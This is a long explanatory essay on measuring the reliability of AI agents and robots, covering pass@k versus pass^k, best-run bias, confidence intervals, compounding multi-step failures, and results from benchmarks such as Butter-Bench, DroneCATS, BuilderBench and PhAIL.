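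Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the standard names for these two quantities. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. They point out that both must be calculated for each task before averaging. If a model always passes one task and never passes another, its average pass rate is 50%, and calculating pass@10 from that average gives 99.9%. The correct figure is 50%, because the model fails the second task however many times it tries.

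The formula also assumes that the model learns nothing between runs. In Embody, newer models did better after seeing their own failed attempts, so their fifth attempt was not equivalent to their first.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is best documented for software agents, because they are cheap to run repeatedly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

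*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested newer models on 507 office tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success rate (58.3%) but second in estimated chance of 20 successes in a row (46.9%).

Reporting only a model's best runs can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training on this kind of task. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. But given 20 attempts at each task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. A best-of-20 curve would be almost flat, even though the trained version is more useful.

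*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, even though accuracy rose a lot. This does not necessarily conflict with Drone-Bench, where average runs reached the level of earlier best runs after about six months, because the paper measures reliability separately from success. One component of its reliability measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the model's success rate. A model that improves from 10% to 90% success on a task therefore scores 0.64 both before and after. The average success rate is a more direct measure of whether a robot will do its job.

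### Why a first crossing tends to come early

A frontier curve takes the highest of many noisy scores, and the highest score usually owes something to luck. Imagine five models that would each average 90% of the baseline over many runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If the errors are normal and independent, each model has a 15.9% chance of scoring at least 100% in a single run. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

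1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%

None of these models is as good as the baseline, but the chart will probably show a crossing. If each model gets ten runs and the chart shows only the best run, a crossing is almost certain. Showing the average of the ten runs instead reduces the standard deviation to 10/√10 = 3.2 points and the chance of a false crossing to about 0.4%.

The effect on the date depends on how fast models improve. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 15 points in this example. If models gain 30 points a year, the best-of-ten curve will reach the baseline about six months before the average does, and if they gain 15, about a year before. The earlier date is correct for when any model first passed, but it is a poor estimate of when models became as good as the baseline.

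Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured a related bias on 14 language model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on the full set. They estimate that the top published scores are 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The two largest errors were on benchmarks with 50 tasks, and halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

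One estimate of the error in SWE-bench Verified scores is 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so they could be due to luck in the choice of problems. The estimate doesn't include random variation in the model's own behaviour, which can be larger. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on the same problems differed by 2.2 to 6 points between its best and worst runs.

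The simplest remedy is to run the winning model again and count only the new runs. In the example with five models, one that passed the baseline by luck would have a 16% chance of passing again in a single new run. Xu and colleagues checked their method on the same principle, choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half.

Chance affects the baseline's score too. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Binary Success* that a comparison between robot policies must allow for uncertainty about both. If the baseline's score also varies by 10 points from run to run, a model that is truly 10 points worse will beat it in 24% of single-run comparisons instead of 16%.

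### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a limited number of trials should come with a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on robot policies generated with language models, uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For *k* successes in *n* trials, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

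[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Mythos Preview completed 11 of 200 kitchen tasks in Embody when it controlled the arm directly. With p̂ = 0.055, the formula becomes

(0.055 + 0.0096 ± 0.0330) / 1.0192

which gives an interval of about 3% to 10%. The model's true success rate could therefore be nearly twice the published 5.5%, or not much more than half of it.

The same formula shows how much the number of trials matters:

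| Trials | No successes | About half succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–56% | 21–94% (2 of 3) | 44–100% |
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% | 72–100% |
| 35 | 0–10% | 36–67% (18 of 35) | 90–100% |
| 200 | 0–2% | 43–57% | 98–100% |

A robot that fails more than half the time could still succeed in three out of three trials. A model that never made the humanoid stand up in 35 trials might still manage it up to 10% of the time. The usual approximation for the margin of error, based on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives zero in both cases, but as Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't mean that the true rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

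Comparing two systems with similar success rates takes many more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each system, at the usual 5% significance level. Snyder and colleagues report that tests on real robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Even in simulation, a small lead may be due to chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified VLA averaged 90.9% on LIBERO tasks and the original 87.9%, a difference the researchers concluded was probably random (p = 0.56).

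Evaluators can learn more from a few real trials by scoring partial progress, since a robot that drops a plate just short of the stove has done better than one that never moved. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores. Evaluators can also supplement the real trials with many simulated ones, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does.

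All these calculations depend on what counts as a separate trial. Mythos Preview's 200 trials covered only 40 tasks, so the interval of 3% to 10% is reasonable for those tasks but too narrow for predicting performance on other kitchen tasks. In the extreme case where the model either always or never completes a given task, repeating each task five times adds no information about new ones. The effective sample size is then 40, and the interval widens to about 2% to 17%.

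Milletarì and Kundu use a simulation of 20 tasks, with 20 runs of each, to show that treating every run as a new task makes the average look more precise than it is. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, was 7.3 percentage points when they calculated it correctly and 2.5 when they counted all 400 runs as separate tasks. More runs of the same tasks would make the second figure smaller still without providing more information about tasks outside the test.

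### Scores given as a percentage of the baseline

Drone-Bench's percentages are easy to mistake for success rates. No model had passed Reconstruct, but if the 47% on that task meant that the model passed 47% of the time, it would have had a 99.8% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns of the same mistake in tests of coding agents. In its example, two programs each pass 40% of their tests, one passing 4 of 10 and the other 2 of 5. Treating the tests as separate attempts gives a pass@5 of 97.6% for the first and 100% for the second, though neither program works.

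The percentage also depends on what a score of zero means. If random movement scores 40, the model 60 and the baseline 80, the model has 75% of the baseline's score but is only halfway between random movement and the baseline.

Many charts cap the percentage at 100, so a model that barely passes looks the same as one that scores three times the baseline. The cap can also change whether a model passes on average. If a model scores 95% of the baseline in nine runs and 160% in the tenth, its average is 101.5%, which is a pass even though it failed nine of the ten runs. If the testers cap each run at 100% before averaging, the average is 95.5% and the model fails.

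If each run's score is capped at 100%, the average can reach 100% only if every run passes. Fable 5's average run reached the baseline on three of the five sub-tasks, but Anthropic does not say whether it capped the scores before averaging them, so the model may have passed those sub-tasks in all ten simulations or in only a few. The number of passes out of ten on each sub-task would show which.

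Averaging over several tasks without a cap can also let very high scores make up for a complete failure. Scores of 180%, 120%, 100%, 100% and 0% average 100%, but a drone that scored 0% on navigation could not reach its destination. Even with a cap, a high average can hide one weak task, as the July frontier's average of 89.4% hid its weak score on Reconstruct.

### When the best run is the right one to count

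The best run is a fair measure when someone can identify a good attempt before the robot moves. If a model writes ten navigation programs, an engineer can test them all in a simulator and install only the best. Even if the other nine are bad, they use some computing time but do no damage.

This only works as well as the check does. Suppose that each program has a 20% chance of being good, so that ten programs include a good one 89% of the time. The engineer tests them in turn and installs the first that passes, using a simulator that accepts every good program but also 10% of the bad ones. A program that passes is then good with probability

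0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

At least one of the ten programs passes 96% of the time, but the engineer ends up with a good program 69% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the engineer installs a bad program that passed in the simulator.

The source of the variation between runs also matters. If a model writes ten different programs and one of them is reliable, choosing that one solves the problem. If a single program succeeds in one flight out of ten because the controls are noisy, there is no reliable program to choose, and the next flight will probably fail. Anthropic's phrase "10 simulations" could describe either case. A tester can tell which by running the best program many more times.

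Retries can be acceptable on a physical robot too, as long as failure is harmless and easy to notice. An arm that misses a sponge can reach for it again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the arm will need five attempts on average, which is slow but may not matter overnight in an empty laboratory.

When the first attempt has consequences, as with a drone that could hit a wall or a person, the relevant measure is the success rate of a single attempt, not the best run. Even a high rate may be too low for regular use. A drone that completes 95% of its flights has only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row.

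Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose work a person approves before it takes effect, and systems that act unattended. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts unattended. A model can therefore be good enough to write drone software for an engineer who tests it, long before anyone should let it write and fly a program unsupervised.

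The best run deserves more weight in judging the risk of misuse. Someone who wants a program that follows people around a building can keep asking the model for new versions and test each one in private. If the model produces a working program once in ten attempts, the failures would delay that person by an afternoon.

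## From passing each part to completing the physical task

A robot can fail even if one of its programs passes its own test every time. The office robot has to map the building, work out where it is, plan a route, drive along it and stop at the kitchen, and one bad step can make the whole trip fail. Each step therefore has to be much more reliable than the whole trip needs to be.

### Multiplying five steps

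Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and that a failure in one step makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The robot completes the trip only if every step succeeds, which happens with probability

0.95⁵ = 77%

To complete 95% of its trips, it would need a success rate on each step of

0.95^(1/5) = 99%

The failure rate of each step would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 100.

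A robot that notices a failed step and tries again does much better. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that the robot notices a failure, a single retry raises the success rate of the step to

p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p at 95%, this gives:

| Failures the robot notices | Success on each step | Success over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% |
| Half | 97.4% | 88% |
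| Four in five | 98.8% | 94% |
| All | 99.75% | 99% |

Detecting failures can therefore help as much as avoiding them. In the grasping study described earlier, about half of GPT-6 Astra's successful episodes contained at least one failed action.

But the formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the robot failed because its map shows a door in the wrong place, it will probably fail again. If four in five failures have a lasting cause like this, even a robot that notices every failure would succeed on at most 96% of steps and 82% of trips. Some failures also make a retry impossible, such as a drone hitting a wall.

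The 77% figure also assumes that the steps fail independently. If all five steps fail on the same 5% of trips, perhaps because a glass wall distorts the laser scanner's readings, the robot completes 95% of its trips. If no two steps fail on the same trip, 25% of trips fail and the robot completes 75%. When each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the completion rate must be between 75% and 95%, so 77% is near the bottom of the range.

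Shared causes of failure make a robot complete more trips than multiplication predicts, so they can't explain a low success rate such as 40%. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time during the trip, the robot would complete at least 75% of its trips. At 40%, either some step does worse on the trip than in its own test, or the trip requires something none of the five tests covered.

### Clean input and real input

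A step often does worse on the trip because its own test supplied perfect input. A navigation program might succeed 95% of the time with a correct map and 40% of the time with the map that the robot made itself. If the other four steps still succeed 95% of the time, the robot completes

0.95⁴ × 0.40 = 33%

of its trips. Fable 5's drone, which passed the Navigate test and then flew into a wall, is probably an example.

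This can happen even if every component has passed. The drone, for example, has 25 centimetres to spare on each side of a doorway. A map that misplaces the doorway by 15 centimetres is good enough on its own, and so is a position estimate with the same error. But if both errors push the drone the same way, it is 30 centimetres off course and hits the frame.

Testers can look for this problem by running each component twice, once with correct input from the simulator and once with the recorded output of the previous component. CaP-X did something similar when it replaced exact object positions with camera and depth readings, and average success fell.

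Tests on recorded input, however, don't measure how a system's mistakes change the input it has to handle next. A drone that drifts left receives input that isn't in a recording made by a drone on course. Measuring this effect requires running the whole system.

### Butter-Bench: six tasks for one errand

Butter-Bench tested language models on a real robot, both on the whole errand of passing the butter and on its separate parts. Sharrock and colleagues used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and ready-made software for mapping and route planning. It has no arms, so people put things on its tray. Each of the six models attempted each task five times.

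| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find some packages | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Work out from pictures which package held the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the person was not at their desk, then ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the person confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
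| Whole errand | Collect butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charging dock within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The best results came from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average over the six tasks at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about the physical world, averaged 27%, so this training did not seem to help.

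Four models completed the whole errand in two runs out of five, although none of them ever detected that a person was absent. Multiplying their success rates on the parts would predict zero completions.

The task definitions explain this. The paper describes the errand as a combination of the other five tasks, but the errand's success criteria did not include choosing between packages or finding someone who had moved, and the 4-metre limit did not apply. Some parts were therefore harder than anything the errand required, so failing a part predicts failing the whole task only when the whole task requires that part.

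A passing result can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result on the Plan task, at 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues put it down to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, even when walls were in the way. After enough failed moves, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner and ended up within 4 metres of its destination.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and sorted the failures into five types: using the tools, reasoning about space, social understanding, interpreting images, and making small movements. They found no single bottleneck, because the models struggled with different things. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked six seconds later, before anyone could reply. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag in the Infer task but turned the robot to get a better view, overshot, and got lost.

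Two weaknesses could also combine. The robot often failed to tell stairs from ramps, and when it drove closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, it went over the edge because of its poor control.

These percentages are rough because each task was run only five times. Two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. The human scores come from three people. The gap between 40% and 95% is too large and too consistent across tasks to be luck, but it was measured on models from 2025. No scores for later models seem to have appeared, so we can't tell from Butter-Bench how much of the gap remains.

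### DroneCATS: arriving without stopping

A robot that has to reach something must also recognise when it has arrived, and a test of navigation alone can miss that skill. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this skill in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, using DroneCATS, a benchmark with a simulated drone.

At each step, the model receives a picture from the drone's camera, the instruction and its own last five actions. It can fly a chosen distance towards a point in the picture, turn on the spot, pause to think, or declare that it has arrived. Ordinary software turns these choices into flight. The model succeeds if it declares arrival at least once while the drone is within 5 metres of the target and the target is in view.

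In the simplest task, the target is visible from the start, 12 to 48 metres away. These are six of the nine models, with 20 attempts each:

| Model | Entered the 5-metre zone | Declared arrival | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 75% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 25% | 0% | 0% |

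Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, entered the zone in 18 of its 20 attempts, more often than any other model, but succeeded in only seven (39% of the 18). When it declared arrival, it still had 63% of the starting distance to go on average. In other attempts, it never declared arrival.

The even smaller Qwen3.5-2B never succeeded. In one pair of flights, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemini 3.7 Flash followed nearly the same line towards a cyclist. Gemini declared arrival and stopped 2.8 metres away. Qwen3.5-2B came within 2.53 metres but did not declare arrival, and it kept flying until time ran out.

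A correct declaration counts even if the drone has already made false ones. On a real job, the first false report might end the search, so the 35% score may overstate how well Qwen3.5-9B would do. Its 90% score for navigation may also be too high, since a drone that merely flies through the zone counts as having entered it.

Park and colleagues conclude that the small models navigate fairly well and that their main weakness is following the rules for declaring arrival. Earlier drone systems could not have revealed this weakness, because separate software decided when the flight was over. An engineer who wanted to use Qwen3.5-9B could do the same by adding a distance sensor and letting a simple program decide when to stop, though the program would still need to know which object was the target.

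Other demands appear only in larger tasks. In a further test, one model commanded four drones at once, each with its own camera, and had to find one of several similar objects by reading a sign or number plate up close. On 70% of the steps where Qwen3.5-9B told all four drones to fly, it gave them the same point in the picture, although their views were different. GPT-5 never did this, but it succeeded in only 20% of these episodes, compared with 80% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. With one drone and an unambiguous target, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost the same success rate.

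### BuilderBench: correct placements and no structure

Stopping at the right moment is easy to name and test, but for some tasks the missing step is an idea that nobody has told the model it needs. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to build structures from cubes with a simulated robot arm. The models received the exact positions of all the cubes as text and could call a routine that picked up a cube and placed it elsewhere.

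The better of two agent designs averaged a success rate above 90% on structures that needed only a sequence of ordinary placements. These easy tasks involved up to nine cubes, so a long sequence alone was not a serious problem.

The 27 hard tasks required more, such as a temporary support or a counterweight. The best agent solved two of them. Success was otherwise almost always zero, although the agents often put some of the cubes in the right places.

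The smallest example is a T made of three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide. The centres of the upper cubes must be 2 centimetres to either side of the middle, directly above the edges of the lower cube, so a slight nudge makes them fall. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach

4 × √2 / 2 = 2.83 centimetres

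from the middle, which leaves 0.83 centimetres of support beyond the centre of each upper cube.

Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and could keep notes between them. It kept placing an upper cube on the unturned lower one, and the cube kept falling off. It finally concluded that two cubes out of three was the best possible result and held one of the upper cubes in the gripper. On a chart of partial progress this would count as 67%, but the model could have repeated the same plan indefinitely without completing the T.

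The retry formula therefore greatly overestimates the chance of success here, because a second attempt helps only if the first failed by chance, not if the plan cannot work.

Another task asked for two cubes stacked in mid-air, which the arm can do by picking up both cubes together and holding them there. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach report in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* that Opus 4.6 instead planned to test whether an invisible base was holding the cubes up. The cubes had landed on the ground in its first attempt, which had already ruled out such a base.

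Ghugare and colleagues think the agents' main weakness was that they explored too little. The agents tried whatever seemed likely to solve the task right away, and rarely did anything just to learn from the result. They also made more basic planning mistakes, such as trying to put a cube where another cube already was. A different harness might help with both problems, for example by prompting the model to test its assumptions before building.

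The tests used one run per task, and the models date from around March 2026 or earlier. The researchers classed a task as hard if ordinary placements would not solve it. Models scored low on these tasks, but the tests did not measure how often such tasks come up in a warehouse or a kitchen. Much useful robot work is closer to the easy group.

### A robot dog in a real office

Berman and colleagues tried some of Embody's navigation tasks on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They ran too few trials to give success rates, so these runs are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail.

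One was the search for the table with the blue X. The robot started about 25 feet (7.6 metres) from the table, facing away from it. The models turned the robot until the table came into view, then walked it forward. Some runs succeeded. The most common failure was stopping more than a metre short, similar to the premature declarations in DroneCATS. Older models also steered the robot to one side of the table and kept reporting that it was getting closer as it walked further away.

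Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table itself and sent the robot driving quickly towards the door, so the researchers had to stop it. A simulator without reflective glass would not have revealed this problem.

The robot could still hit an object that the model had recognised. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a crosshair in the centre of its camera picture. It correctly identified a small bin, which would have passed a test of object recognition. It then noted that the bin was to the left of the crosshair and decided that the way was clear. But the bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

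No model completed a loop of the office corridor using only the camera, whatever harness or help the researchers tried. Some models walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others incorrectly inferred that they had turned into the next corridor, then turned again and went the wrong way.

The corridor loop shows why unnoticed mistakes are so damaging. Suppose a loop has four corners and a model takes each one correctly 80% of the time. It would complete 41% of loops if it never recovered from a mistake, and 85% if it noticed every mistake and could go back for a second try. The models in the real office often lost track of which corridor the robot was in, so they lacked this ability to notice and correct mistakes. The robot had most of the necessary skills but still failed the task, as in Project Fetch, where Opus 4.7 could line up with the ball but not bring it back.

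### When one repair completes the task

The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic reading. If a single weak step is responsible for almost all the failures, repairing it makes the whole task succeed abruptly. These two invented robots both complete about 5% of their trips:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four of the steps | 98% each | 55% each |
| Success on the fifth step | 5% | 55% |
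| Trips completed | 5% | 5% |
| Trips completed if the fifth step improves to 95% | 88% | 9% |

Someone who watched only complete trips could not tell these robots apart. Robot A needs one repair to become fairly reliable, while Robot B needs better versions of every component. Anthropic thinks the Drone-Bench mission will suddenly become possible once a model can do the reconstruction, which implies that Fable 5's drone is like Robot A.

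Butter-Bench is a real example of this kind of repair. Sharrock and colleagues first designed it as one long errand with the 4-metre limit on every move. The models consistently failed to navigate under this rule, so the researchers could not see how they would have handled the later steps. When the final version of the errand dropped the limit, four of the six models each completed it in two runs out of five. Removing one obstacle raised their completion rate from almost nothing to 40%, but other weaknesses kept it from rising further.

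DroneCATS shows that the same fix can help one model much more than another. If a perfect stopping rule turned every entry into the 5-metre zone into a success, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate would rise from 35% to 90%, and GPT-5's from 60% to 65%. Stopping accounts for nearly all of Qwen3.5-9B's failures, whereas GPT-5 usually fails because it never enters the zone.

Embody's cursor was a less complete fix. It helped Mythos Preview a great deal on the kitchen tasks, but the model still failed more than two-thirds of the time, so a lack of precise measurements was not the only cause of its failures.

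### How to test for a last bottleneck

The most direct test is to replace the suspected component with one that works and run the whole task again. For Drone-Bench, Fable 5's other four programs would run with the map from Andon Labs' reference algorithm. If the drone then flew between rooms and found the person in 18 of 20 flights, reconstruction would be the last serious bottleneck. If it got through the first doorway but lost its position in the second room, there would also be a localization problem that went unnoticed because of the bad map.

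The opposite replacement is to run Andon Labs' own navigation program with Fable 5's map. If the drone still hit the wall, the map would be bad enough to cause the crash by itself. But this would not show that Fable 5's other programs were good, because they would not have been flying the drone.

When replacing a component is impractical, a person can help the robot past the point of failure and let it continue. For example, a tester could carry the drone through the doorway, correct its position estimate and see whether it manages the next room. This is less convincing than a full run because the intervention also removes any small errors that had built up, but it can still reveal a second problem with little effort.

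It also helps to look at where failures occur over many runs. If 19 of 20 runs fail at the doorway, that step clearly needs work, but the robot reached the later steps only once. The fair measure of a later step is its success rate in the runs that reached it, and one run is almost no evidence either way.

Newer models offer another test of Anthropic's prediction. GPT-6 Astra has reportedly passed all five Drone-Bench baselines, including Reconstruct. If its five programs, joined together without further engineering, flew the real mission in most of 20 attempts, that would support the prediction. If they mostly failed, that would mean either that the Reconstruct baseline was too low for the flight or that the mission needed something the five tests don't measure.

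## From success in tests to work that robots are used for

A drone that completed the Drone-Bench mission in 18 of 20 flights would have passed a demanding test, but few businesses could use it every day without someone to deal with the failed flights. For regular work, a robot has to do the job thousands of times at a reasonable speed, with objects and in places that nobody prepared for it. Its cost, including the pay of whoever helps when it fails, also has to be lower than that of the alternative.

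### How often someone has to help

Suppose a robot arm makes 4,000 picks in an eight-hour shift, about one every seven seconds. A person has to fix every failed pick, and each fix takes two minutes.

| Success rate | Interventions per shift | Working time between them | Person's time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 2.4 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 99% | 40 | 12 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 99.9% | 4 | 2 h | 8 min |

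At a 95% success rate, one person would spend most of the shift looking after one robot. At 99%, the same person could look after up to six robots, and at 99.9% up to 60. Both numbers would be lower in practice because several robots will sometimes fail at once. The step from 99% to 99.9% would be barely visible on a progress chart, but it cuts interventions by a factor of ten.

A robot that can fix its own mistakes needs less help. If it recovers from nine failures in ten, a 95% success rate leads to 20 interventions instead of 200. A buyer should therefore ask how often the robot needs help, because this can be much less often than it misses a grasp.

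Few tests are long enough to show this reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, testers would need to see about 3,000 picks in a row without a failure. A robot with a perfect score in 35 trials could still have a true success rate of 90%, which would mean 400 interventions per shift.

### Epoch AI's ratings

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report for the research institute Epoch AI, rated 14 tasks by how close robots are to doing them autonomously. For each task they considered whichever robot did it best, and they excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator. The ratings have five stages:

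1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities fairly reliably in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value.

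| Task | Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater inspection | Production | Several vehicles already do it commercially |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed |
| Food delivery | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones serve small zones in several cities |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs work at an airport in Japan |
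| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | A humanoid from the company Figure worked for an hour at a claimed 95% accuracy |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Robots have used exposed ports, but none has tried a cramped PC case |
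| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing |

The stage a task has reached depends on how broadly the task is defined. Robots from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If the tasks had been defined as folding towels and connecting battery packs, both would probably have reached at least the pilot stage.

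The evidence also varies in quality. Interviews with roboticists suggested that warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. In the example above, 99% reliability means 40 interventions per shift, and 99.9% means four. Epoch AI had not revised the ratings by August 2026.

### Why transfer matters most

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that particular lock.

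A warehouse robot needs little transfer because the company can arrange the building around it and keep it that way. A home changes constantly, so a household robot should be able to handle new objects, such as new pans, without being retrained. Among household tasks, robots have progressed furthest in laundry folding and tidying, partly because they have shown some transfer there. One of Physical Intelligence's policies folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in.

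Navigation is further along because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Most of the robots that carry people or goods through buildings also work in places that someone has already mapped, so they avoid the step at which Fable 5's drone failed and flew into a wall.

Progress in robotics can look different to a researcher than to a user. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, which he expected to take years to solve. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Rivière and Denain report that its robots' average success rate on these tasks was about 52%.

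### Can long hours make up for slow work?

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they don't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

The household argument is convincing, but for a business, 20-hour days only partly make up for a robot's slowness. Twenty hours is two and a half eight-hour shifts, so a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower than a person and still match one worker's daily output. Figure's package sorter was about four times slower, so in 20 hours it would do five hours of human work, and a robot ten times slower than a person would do two. A company could buy more robots, but whether that makes sense depends on their price.

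The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has proposed a measure called Worken that takes speed into account. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains that Worken multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each worked 20 hours at a quarter of the benchmark would score 50 hours. Worken is more informative than the number of robots sold, but it doesn't show whether the work paid for the robots, and an easy benchmark would inflate the score.

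### PhAIL: robot policies against a person at the controls

The best public measurements of this kind come from PhAIL, a leaderboard run by Positronic Robotics. It uses measures such as units per hour and time between failures because companies judge automation by them, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026).

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. None of the policies could do this without training on the task, so each learned from the same 449 demonstrations, which lasted about 13 hours. During the tests, the operator did not know which policy was running.

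For comparison, a person controlled the same arm remotely. The person and the policy used the same gripper, so the result shows how well the policy controls the arm rather than how much better human hands are. The average times below count an unrecoverable failure, such as an item lost outside the bins, as 240 seconds.

| Controller | Average time per item | Share of the person's throughput | Trials with a safety stop |
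|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – |
| π₀.₅ | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

Even the best policies were about seven times slower than the person, and the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. The seemingly low safety-stop rates are not comparable to the failure rates per pick in the earlier example, because each trial involved many items and the rates leave out items that the robot dropped outside the bins.

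PhAIL's makers gave a lower figure in April, when their slides for *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) put the best model at 5% of human throughput, with about four minutes between human assists. That would be about 120 assists in an eight-hour shift. The two throughput figures may use different human references. Arkhangelskiy also mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for someone using their hands. A warehouse manager would want the comparison with people using their hands, since few warehouses employ people to pick by remote control.

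The tests also gave a small example of poor transfer. When the researchers changed whether the camera and the bin were on the same side of the setup, GR00T's completion rate shifted by 22 percentage points.

These results cover one arm and one kind of job, and Arkhangelskiy used each policy's default training method without tuning it. Vulcan's speed suggests that a company specialising in picking could do much better. PhAIL is better evidence of what a buyer can expect from a freely available policy after modest training than of what robots can do at their best.

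### How many jobs could robots do, and at what price?

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) addresses the same question for the whole US economy. Its two best-known results are that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks and are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. These figures are easy to misread together because they are shares of different totals.
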